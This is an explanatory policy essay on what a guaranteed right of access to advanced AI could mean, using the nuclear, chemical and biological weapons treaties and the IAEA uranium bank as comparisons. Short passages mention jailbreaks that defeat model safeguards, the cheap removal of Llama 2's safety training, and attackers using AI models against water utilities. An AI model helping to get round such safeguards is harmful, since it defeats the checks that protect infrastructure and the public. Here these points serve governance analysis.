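# Conditions on access to advanced AI for peaceful and beneficial uses

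## What would it mean to guarantee access to advanced AI?

An access guarantee is a binding promise that a state, organisation or person meeting stated conditions may obtain a technology or keep using it. For advanced AI, the technology is a small group of highly capable general-purpose models and the specialised chips needed to train and run them. Governments, companies and researchers want these for medicine, science, industry and the defence of computer networks, and most of them cannot make their own. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) named the United States and China as the main homes of frontier developers and pointed out that single companies control whole steps of chip production, such as Nvidia in chip design and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A state or company that controls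 the technology is a supplier, and one that seeks or receives it is a recipient.

Suppliers hesitate to guarantee access to advanced AI because it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. People who write about this often start from nuclear power. CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, uses as a template the nuclear system, in which states let peaceful reactors spread while controlling the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs; 32 countries now run nuclear power plants, and nine have nuclear weapons. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but AI has no such treaty. Countries import AI mostly through published models, paid connections to foreign developers and consumer subscriptions, and Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, considers none of these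 reliable enough for something a state depends on.

### What a supplier can hand over

"Access" can refer to at least six different things, which differ a good deal in what the supplier can see and stop afterwards.

Chips are the most tangible form of access. Once they are installed in a foreign data centre, the seller ordinarily cannot see what runs on them or turn them off, so the remaining controls are legal and administrative. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a US rule of November 2026 requires exporters to warn buyers that certain later changes of use need new government approval. Under the rule, regulators also expect exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers.

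With remote access, a customer uses the computing power of hardware in somebody else's data centre, typically by renting it, and never receives the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the term this general meaning, though the rule leaves it undefined. The provider keeps much more control than a seller of chips does. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), it can verify who the customer is, measure how much computing the customer uses, and probably tell a very large training run from the everyday running of a finished model. It can also close the account, which providers do routinely. It cannot check the customer's code or data without looking at them directly, so it may know that a customer is training a large model without knowing the purpose.

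Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. A developer that hosts a model itself can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model, according to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Licence terms still apply, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that they provide little practical security, citing the alleged military use of Meta's published models despite a licence that forbade it. A supplier can also give weights privately to one vetted recipient, which limits the number of copies but gives the supplier no control over how the recipient uses its own. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the US government formally dropped an export control on model weights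 in November 2026. The government had said earlier that it would not enforce the wider rule that included this control.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and the customer sends requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The developer can see requests and answers as far as its privacy terms allow, and can block a request, change the model or end the customer's access. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) contrasts this continuing control with the unrestricted use that published weights allow. The earlier essay *Structured access* (2022) supplied the general idea that a developer can control how people use software, as well as who gets information about it.

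A restricted version is a hosted model with some capabilities withheld. The supplier can monitor and stop use just as it could with the full model, and it has less to watch for. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) notes that only developers can limit a model's features in this way, whereas a cloud company may only be able to remove the model altogether. A developer can then offer the capabilities withheld from the general public to vetted users, through a programme known as trusted access. OpenAI did this with the strongest defensive features of its GPT-5.6 model, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

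Finally, a supplier can keep the model and share only what it produces, such as a medicine or a repair for faulty software. After delivery, the supplier has nothing to monitor or switch off, though it can decline to help next time. The recipient gets the benefit without the capability to produce it, and somebody else decides which diseases and software to work on first.

The forms of access in this list that give the recipient more independence leave the supplier with less control. If a state holds a model's weights, a foreign government that changes its mind cannot take them back, even if the state uses them to attack. A guarantee of "access" that doesn't specify the form commits the supplier to very little, because the supplier could satisfy it with a cut-down model or a shipment of medicine.

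### How much the promise obliges others to do

A guarantee of freedom from interference in developing one's own AI would require the least of others. Other states would have to refrain from, for example, sabotage or pressing third countries to withhold parts. The guarantee would most naturally be held by states, and their companies would benefit through them. Most states would gain little from it at the frontier. Leicht argues that every country except the United States and China is already outmatched in capital, energy, chips and talent, and that the frontier keeps advancing. The guarantee would be more useful to a state content with a model one generation behind. It is hard to settle whether a refusal to sell counts as interference, because when only one company makes a necessary machine, a government can stop a foreign project about as effectively by declining to license the machine's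 export as by forbidding the project.

A duty to supply goes much further. A state could accept one by promising to grant export licences, and a company could do so by contract. The duty might be owed to a government, a hospital or a bank. Recent events suggest that the world is far from this. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to 12 chosen US technology companies and another 40 organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that officials from eight European national cybersecurity agencies spoke to the news outlet POLITICO. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks about the model, and that agency had not been able to test the model. The think tank ORF Middle East concluded that foreign institutions cannot legally compel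 a private American company to give them what their regulators think their financial systems need.

Leicht proposes a framework agreement between a government and a major developer, which would specify what the government itself receives and set guarantees for private contracts made under it. Suppliers can fairly object to any such duty because computing power is scarce, and a company that must provide it to one customer may have to ration another. Dennis and colleagues add that moving resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, which might eventually harm the recipients too.

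A guarantee of equal treatment would require whoever decides on applications, whether a developer or a licensing office, to judge every applicant by the same criteria. It would not guarantee approval. Individuals and companies could hold it as easily as states could. A breach would be hard to prove. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined Mythos, while Europe was excluded. The institute had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing at least 16 models, and The Decoder attributes Europe's exclusion largely to the lack of a comparable body. The difference in access could reflect discrimination or a single standard that only the British met.

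Identical terms can also shut people out. Dennis and colleagues observe that in January 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus worldwide, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries.

Protection against sudden withdrawal matters to a recipient that has already built something on its access to AI. Leicht separates three dangers: rising prices, throttled supply and an outright cut-off. Competition between suppliers helps with rising prices. Throttling is harder to guard against, because nobody can stockpile AI capability and a supplier can always claim a shortage. He considers a cut-off a drastic step that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time, but no importer can rule it out completely.

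A developer's promise is not enough to guarantee access, because a company's contract does not bind the government that can order it to stop. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that by early July 2026 the US government had lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with the supplier's government does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the hazards of sharing AI, because a powerful state could use access to press a weaker one into policies against the weaker state's interests.

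Security officials can reply that letting strangers use a dangerous model is tolerable only because access can be withdrawn at once. Both sides have a point, and this promise is probably the hardest of the four to write well.

### A hypothetical water utility

Suppose a water utility abroad asks a US developer for a model that finds flaws in the utility's own control software. Developers already restrict models with this ability, because attackers could use the same flaws that engineers want to repair to break in.

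Utilities have reason to ask for access to advanced AI, because attackers are using it against them. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write tools against Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and run pumps. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026), which reported the warning, also describes a coordinated attack on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota that July. An unidentified intruder also used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the security firm Dragos concluded that the models sped up known methods but produced no new ones, and that the intruder never got into the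 control systems.

A flaw-finding model might still do less for the utility than its managers hope. The July attackers exploited no conventional software flaw, and weak passwords let intruders into dozens of American water systems, according to a study by the security firm Securin covered in TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*. Finding a flaw also doesn't repair it, and the study found that 42% of the flaws had no fix. So the utility may need help more than it needs a model. SC Media's *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas* describes a six-month US government pilot in which companies will give Texas utilities security and AI tools at no cost. A foreign utility could receive something similar, or finished repairs, or a restricted version of the model that points out flaws but will not write a working attack. Finding flaws and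 turning them into attacks are different abilities. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media in the summer of 2026 that one openly published Chinese model had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at detecting a common type of flaw, while no such model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

Now suppose the developer agrees. Misuse is using a capability for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the user is authorised. Diversion is passing a technology, or the capability it gives, to a user or use that the terms of access do not allow. If one of the utility's engineers uses the model to attack a neighbouring country's waterworks, an authorised user has misused it. If the utility lends its login to an outside contractor whom the terms exclude, it has diverted the capability, even if the contractor does no harm. The two often occur together, as when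 a thief steals the login and uses the model to attack someone, but they call for different remedies.

Identity checks don't stop the engineer, who has given a real name and employer. The developer has to examine the engineer's requests, refuse them, and close the account if they continue. Developers do this with model safeguards, which include refusal training, monitoring and classifiers (smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and outputs). The engineer may still get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats them, leaving only suspension and legal penalties.

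A classifier, by contrast, may miss the contractor, because the contractor's requests can look just like the utility's ordinary maintenance. A log of who connected and from where might expose the contractor, and so might an inspection. Before supplying anything, the developer can also check who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product (a know-your-customer check). Verification safeguards, a term from nuclear inspection, are the records, inspections and measurements that show whether a recipient keeps to its terms.

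All this assumes the developer still hosts the model. If it had handed over the weights, it would not see the engineer's requests or the contractor's login, and the refusals built into the model would give little protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model published by Meta, for less than $200 of computing. An inspector could check that the utility's copy was still in the building, but would have trouble showing that no second copy existed.

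The utility's request raises three questions. May the utility have access, and in what form? If it had a right to access and then attacked someone, would that right still protect it, for instance by obliging the developer to keep the service running? What terms would prevent both misuse by the utility and diversion to someone else?

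## What do existing treaties promise about peaceful technology?

States have bargained over dual-use technology in treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each treaty bans a weapon for most or all of its members and also makes some promise about the peaceful technology closest to that weapon. The promises combine four guarantees to varying degrees: freedom from interference, a duty to supply, equal treatment and protection against sudden withdrawal. Nearly all the promises require less of suppliers than their wording first suggests.

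### The nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets different rules for two groups of members. Article I forbids the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help states without such weapons acquire them. In Article II, all other members promise not to receive or build nuclear weapons, or seek help in building them. Article IV came about because many of the states making this promise wanted a clause that recognised their civilian programmes, according to *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a guide from the US non-proliferation organisation NTI.

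Its first paragraph begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). This is a rule for interpreting the treaty, and it does not require other states to refrain from anything. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) argues that the treaty only recognises a right states already had as sovereigns, without granting or enlarging it. Goodman spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, so this is a supplier country's reading, but the treaty's wording supports it. A government that declines to sell a reactor, or persuades a third country not to sell one, does not clearly violate this paragraph.

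The right also comes with the condition that states exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it covers a power reactor but not a weapons programme that uses one. The paragraph omits Article III, which contains the duty to accept inspection. That leaves some room to argue about whether a state keeps the right if it hides material from inspectors but nobody can prove it is building a bomb. Goodman and EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* both treat the right as subject to Article III too. Article III binds these states in any case, but the drafters could have settled the argument by citing it in the paragraph.

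Article IV(2) looks much more like a duty to supply, but the negotiating history suggests that it was never meant to force a sale. The parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part in it. Those "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications, with consideration for poorer regions. Goodman reports that several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-making technology and obligations to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States told the others that the clause would not override export controls or intellectual property, or compel suppliers to provide anything. Because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text together, Goodman considers American statements about its meaning authoritative.

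Some members read "fullest possible" more broadly, as requiring active cooperation with no strict limits beyond Articles I and II. Developing countries have long complained about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states whose controls go further than the NPT requires, especially for enrichment. Goodman sees little empirical evidence that these controls infringe anyone's rights. The complaint is hard to settle because, as the EU course points out, states have never agreed on criteria for judging whether a member has complied with Article IV. A refused buyer therefore has no accepted way to show a breach.

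The most specific supply commitment in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions. Most states in the 1960s believed these could be used to dig canals. Article V requires that the benefits reach states without nuclear weapons on a "non-discriminatory basis", at a charge that is "as low as possible" and excludes the cost of research and development. The recipient would get the canal but not the explosive device, which Article I prohibits transferring. No state provides such explosions today. The cost of cleaning up afterwards made the idea unattractive, and NTI notes that states now see any nuclear explosion as a violation of the norm against testing.

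The treaty's firmest rule on exports, Article III(2), forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. Article III(3) softens this rule by requiring inspectors to avoid hampering economic development and peaceful trade.

Donors have given more help than the treaty text promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this growth is about 50 percent more than rising prices, population growth and new members can explain. He says donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries as a visible reward for joining. He also concludes that "expressions of rights have no practical effect". That may be too strong, since the donors he describes were responding to expectations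 that Article IV had helped to create.

The NPT meets the four guarantees only in part. It recognizes, with qualifications, the freedom to develop nuclear energy. It also creates a duty to cooperate, but nobody has settled what that duty requires. It contains the words "without discrimination", though only states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection. It doesn't protect against sudden withdrawal of supply, because no article limits when a supplier may stop deliveries.

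### How nuclear inspectors look for diversion

Under Article III(1) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons accepts verification safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" that it controls. This material includes natural uranium, thorium, enriched uranium and plutonium. The IAEA negotiates an agreement with each state and then carries out the checks.

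The core of the work is a stock audit. The state declares its facilities and its nuclear material. Operators record every receipt, shipment and known loss, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh items, take samples and compare what they find with the reports. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved it. At the end of each accounting period the operator measures everything on site, which gives a figure for material unaccounted for:

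material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 150 kg. It should hold 350 kg. If only 349 kg is measured, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measuring error, or somebody may have taken it. The problem is worse in bigger plants, since a one percent error in a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year would be 80 kg.

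The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge whether such a gap matters. Its safeguards glossary, excerpted on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines this as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 125 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment or about 28 kg at 90 percent. For low-enriched uranium, which most power reactors burn, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the minimum that a bomb must contain.

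Some critics consider the IAEA's "significant quantity" thresholds far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a builder with low technical skill needs 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, while a highly skilled one needs 3 kg. For highly enriched uranium, the figures are 16 kg and 5 kg. If the estimates are right, a skilled state could make two such bombs from less than one significant quantity of plutonium. Lowering the thresholds would make inspections harder, though, because inspectors would have to detect smaller amounts of missing material with the same instruments.

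How quickly a diversion is discovered matters as much as how much material is taken. The glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA tries to discover a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, so it has traditionally set shorter deadlines for material closer to use in a bomb: a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot stop material from leaving a site, but they can raise the alarm, and the prospect of their doing so early is meant to deter the state from trying.

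An audit of declared material will also miss a plant that the state never declared, so the IAEA offers an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. An undated IAEA brochure counted 136 states with one in force. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that each state is responsible for guarding the material against theft, and that the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection. The five nuclear-weapon states submit to inspection only voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusion for 2024 about these states covered only "selected facilities".

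The whole method relies on the fact that taking plutonium away leaves less behind, which is not true of copying a model's weights.

### The chemical convention

Industry uses toxic chemicals in enormous amounts, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, made its ban depend on a chemical's purpose rather than on toxicity alone. Article II classes every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the "types and quantities" must be consistent with those purposes.

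The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. They also include protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin.

The water utility from the earlier example could lawfully keep chlorine to disinfect its supply, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if the army loaded it into shells. The condition about quantities deals with the cases in between, because inspectors can measure how much chlorine a utility holds even though they can't inspect its intentions. A small-town utility with enough chlorine for a capital city would have to explain why it needed so much.

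This test also works well for new inventions. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine which chemicals are subject to routine verification. A new nerve agent that appears on no list is still covered by the ban as soon as it is invented.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has extensive verification rules. Each state must make declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, and a separate regime under Article VI covers the chemical industry. Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, according to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's national authority (NACWC). No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because openly accusing another government is diplomatically risky and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found no violation.

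Article XI, "Economic and Technological Development", contains the promise about trade. Members have the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals, and they accept the same duty as in the NPT to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange". Article XI also goes further than the NPT. Members must not maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful chemical trade and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". They must not use the convention as grounds for measures it does not provide for or permit, and they must review their trade rules to make them consistent with its purpose.

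A buyer who is refused can read this as a ban on export controls between members. The exporter can reply that Article I forbids helping anyone in any way to make chemical weapons, so screening customers is compatible with the convention and may even be necessary. The word "incompatible" is consistent with both arguments. Some members have for years made the first argument against the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which exporting states coordinate their licensing. OPCW's *States Parties Bring Forward Ideas to Promote Peaceful Uses of Chemistry* (2016) describes a workshop, held 19 years after the convention took effect, on a framework for the "full implementation" of Article XI.

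Although that dispute is unresolved, the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest of the three weapons treaties to guaranteeing freedom from interference, because its Article XI limits what other members may do. The article also favours equal treatment among members. But it neither requires companies to sell nor guarantees that a supply will continue once it has begun. Under Article XII, members can restrict or suspend a violator's rights and privileges, as they did in 2021 when they took away Syria's vote. The NPT has no comparable article.

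### The biological convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses a similar test. Members may not hold a biological agent or toxin unless its type and amount have a "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the Acronym Institute's copy of the text. Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose for biological agents than for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a small sample within days.

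Article X(1) of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text on Lewik, follows the nuclear exchange clause almost word for word. The parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. Those able to do so must also cooperate in preventing disease. Article X(2) also requires the parties to avoid hampering economic development, as the nuclear treaty does.

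The convention has no inspectorate to check that members keep this promise. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a member that suspects a violation can consult the other members under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. States spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

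The lack of inspectors hurts honest recipients as well as nervous suppliers. A country that wants a large fermenter for vaccines cannot point to a clean report from an international body, as a country buying reactor fuel can. The supplier has to judge the buyer using its own intelligence and licensing rules, and the buyer may see a refusal as prejudice. Verification would remove one defensible reason for refusing, though the supplier would still be free to refuse.

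Article X therefore imposes roughly the same obligation as Article IV(2) of the NPT, a general duty to cooperate but no duty to supply, and provides less evidence to rely on. It does not protect anyone against withdrawal or set a standard for comparing one refused applicant with another.

### A reserve of reactor fuel

The nuclear system has one working arrangement that deals directly with withdrawal. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used to make reactor fuel, and the IAEA estimates that this could power a large city for three years. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the last cylinders arrived in December 2019. Donors gave $150 million, enough for about 20 years of operation, according to NucNet.

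A state cannot use the bank as an ordinary shop. The IAEA sets five criteria, two concerning need and three concerning the state's record:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot obtain the fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means;
- the agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the state;
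- the agency's board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the state;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the fuel it receives.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. This is probably the most valuable feature for a recipient, because the board made the political decisions when it approved the criteria, and governments that may dislike the applicant do not vote on each request. Politics can still affect eligibility through the fourth criterion, which excludes a state while a safeguards question about it remains before the board. India, Israel and Pakistan do not currently qualify because their safeguards agreements cover only particular items.

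The recipient pays the full cost of refilling the bank, so the arrangement protects the recipient against a cut-off in supply but not against high prices. It must use the uranium only as power-reactor fuel and never for a military purpose. It needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on. Another plant still has to turn the bank's hexafluoride into finished fuel, and a government that controlled that plant could keep a reactor idle.

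Nobody appears to have drawn on the reserve. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operator confirmed receiving no request since December 2019. In May 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* still put the stock at 90 tonnes. It is hard to say whether this counts as success. A last-resort reserve should go unused while the market works, and it may discourage suppliers from trying to cut off fuel. It may also be so small and subject to so many conditions that no government includes it in its plans.

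In Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium*, Sam Nunn, the former US senator who led the project, said he hoped it would encourage countries to stay out of enrichment. The bank's lack of orders does not show whether any country did. The bank avoids an earlier mistake by not requiring states to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. When President George W. Bush made that a condition of his 2004 offer of reliable fuel, some suspected a scheme to take away their rights, Goodman recalls.

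Of all these instruments, the uranium bank gives the clearest protection against sudden withdrawal. It also creates a narrow duty to supply and applies the same criteria to all applicants. It can do this because uranium, unlike AI capability, can be stockpiled. The UK-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance needs no stockpile because it relies on a promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts.

### The right to share in scientific progress

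The promises described so far are between states, whereas human rights law gives individuals a claim. Article 15(1)(b) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their scientific work and recognises the value of international scientific cooperation.

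Article 2 of the covenant allows states to realise its rights gradually, but they must take steps to do so using the maximum of their available resources, and they must not discriminate in the meantime. General Comment No. 25 (2020), from the UN committee that monitors the covenant, is an influential interpretation of how these duties apply to science, though it does not bind states in the way the covenant does. Under the comment, states should make scientific benefits available, accessible without discrimination, of good quality and acceptable to the people who use them. Access to applications that are critical to health and other basic rights is among the more urgent duties. The committee also adopts a strong presumption against backward steps, so a government that cut off an existing benefit would have to justify doing so.

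General Comment 25 names artificial intelligence among the new technologies whose benefits states should spread and whose risks they should reduce. It says governments should impose a duty of human rights due diligence on private actors, especially big technology companies. It allows limits on access, but these must have a basis in law, serve the general welfare and be proportionate, and states should choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A government that restricts access must therefore justify doing so, whereas under Article III(2) of the NPT the exporter may not ship until safeguards are in place.

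Equal treatment is the covenant's strongest guarantee, and the presumption against backward steps adds some protection against withdrawal of access. The duty to supply is real but gradual, and it falls mainly on a person's own government, which may have no advanced AI to distribute. The committee asks richer states to share scientific benefits across borders, especially in a pandemic, but a foreign hospital would be unlikely to succeed in using that request to make a developer give it access. China ratified the covenant in 2001, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has never ratified it.

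## Has the right to peaceful nuclear energy protected weapons programmes?

No binding guarantee of access to advanced AI exists yet, so nobody can observe whether one would protect people who misuse it. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and critics have long complained that it helps states build bombs. President George W. Bush argued in February 2004 that the treaty had created a "loophole" by promoting every kind of civilian nuclear technology, including the kinds that make bomb material. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, recalls that speech and finds it hard to see why the treaty, as governments currently interpret it, deserves much support as a barrier to proliferation.

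The complaint combines three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the right works as a legal defence, so that a state caught cheating can show that sanctioning it or refusing to supply it is unlawful. The second is that the right provides a cover story, because a state that wants a bomb can call its enrichment plant a fuel plant and other governments can't easily prove otherwise. The third is that the right gives a head start, because a state can do most of the work for a weapon openly and legally, then leave the treaty and do the rest.

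### Does Article IV cover enrichment and reprocessing?

Much of the legal argument concerns enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can produce material for power stations or bombs, and the treaty does not mention them.

On the broad reading of the treaty, a member without nuclear weapons may do anything short of making one. Both the text and the negotiating history support this reading. Article IV covers the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy without excepting any technology, and Article II bans weapons but not fuel. The preamble offers all members the technological by-products of weapons development. Goodman reports that the United States told other governments during the negotiations that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product, provided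 both were under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968.

The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily quotes Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former chairman of the IAEA's board, as saying that until the mid-1970s "nuclear explosions were banned, and everything else was allowed". According to Sokolski, most foreign ministries still took roughly this view in 2010, including those of Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Iran and the United States.

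Sokolski himself argues for a narrower right. He reads the condition about Articles I and II as including the inspection duty in Article III, because a state without nuclear weapons that refused inspection would implicitly violate Article II. The 2000 Review Conference named all three articles in its final statement. He also thinks inspectors cannot detect the diversion of separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or material from fuel-making plants early enough for other states to intervene, because too little work is needed to turn the material into a bomb. He points to plants in Japan and Britain that could not account for all their weapons-usable material. He doubts that the treaty protects an activity as peaceful if inspectors cannot safeguard it.

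The mandate for the negotiations gives this reading its best historical support. In Resolution 2028 of 1965, the UN General Assembly set five principles for the treaty, the first of which was that it should contain no loopholes through which states could spread nuclear weapons (Herrera and Credi, 2025, *Nuclear Weapons 2*). A right to come within weeks of a bomb looks very much like such a loophole. Sokolski also notes that members abandoned peaceful nuclear explosions, without amending the treaty, once the benefits proved worthless. He reasons that they could likewise stop treating loss-making reprocessing as a benefit of nuclear energy.

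Practice since 1970 mostly counts against his view. Almost every government gave up on peaceful explosions, whereas Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium under inspection for decades, and few governments accuse them of breaking the treaty. Article III requires a state to accept safeguards, but it doesn't withdraw protection from material that is hard to inspect. Resolution 2028 also supports both sides. Its second principle called for an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons, and a rule that let only some members make fuel would upset that balance.

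Goodman takes a position between the two that fits the evidence better. In his view, the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing but gives no state an explicit right to them. Work under IAEA safeguards is presumed peaceful, and a state loses that presumption if it diverts material or operates in secret. Under this reading, a state that cheats has little legal defence, but one that follows every rule may still come very close to having a bomb.

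### Article IV as a legal defence

India never joined the NPT and so could not invoke Article IV, but it had promised peaceful use in return for foreign equipment. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because many governments still expected to dig canals with nuclear charges and India's promises had not expressly excluded such explosions. Even so, according to Sokolski, the United States and most other nuclear suppliers cut India off from most controlled civilian goods.

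India recovered its access three decades later without winning the legal argument. The United States began negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement with India in 2005, and the main exporting states exempted it from their usual rules in 2008. Sokolski notes that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then called for similar treatment. India probably succeeded more because Washington valued it as a partner than because of anything it had said about peaceful use.

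Iran, a treaty member that has invoked Article IV throughout, has tested the legal defence much more thoroughly. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had pursued undeclared nuclear activities, and in September 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions that restricted Iran's nuclear work, as it also did with Iraq and North Korea. Article IV did not prevent this because the Council acts under the UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties. Goodman adds that the IAEA has also suspended membership privileges for non-compliance without conflicting with Article IV.

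Enforcement was often weak. Sokolski complained in 2010 that the United States and its allies had not seriously penalised Iran or North Korea. The cause seems to have been a lack of political will, because neither the UN Security Council nor the IAEA's board had accepted that a right to peaceful nuclear energy excused a breach of safeguards.

Iran also argues that Israel and the United States violated its rights when they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. This complaint is stronger than the one about sanctions, but Article IV adds little to it. Many countries consider attacks on nuclear facilities a breach of the laws of war, and that rule would apply even to a state with no right to enrich. In practice the right did not protect Iran's sites, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

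### Article IV as a cover story

A state needs no legal defence if other governments are never sure that it is cheating. Centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, work the same way whether the product goes to a power station or a warhead, so an NPT member can give an innocent explanation for owning thousands of them. Under a treaty that banned enrichment, the machines alone would prove a violation.

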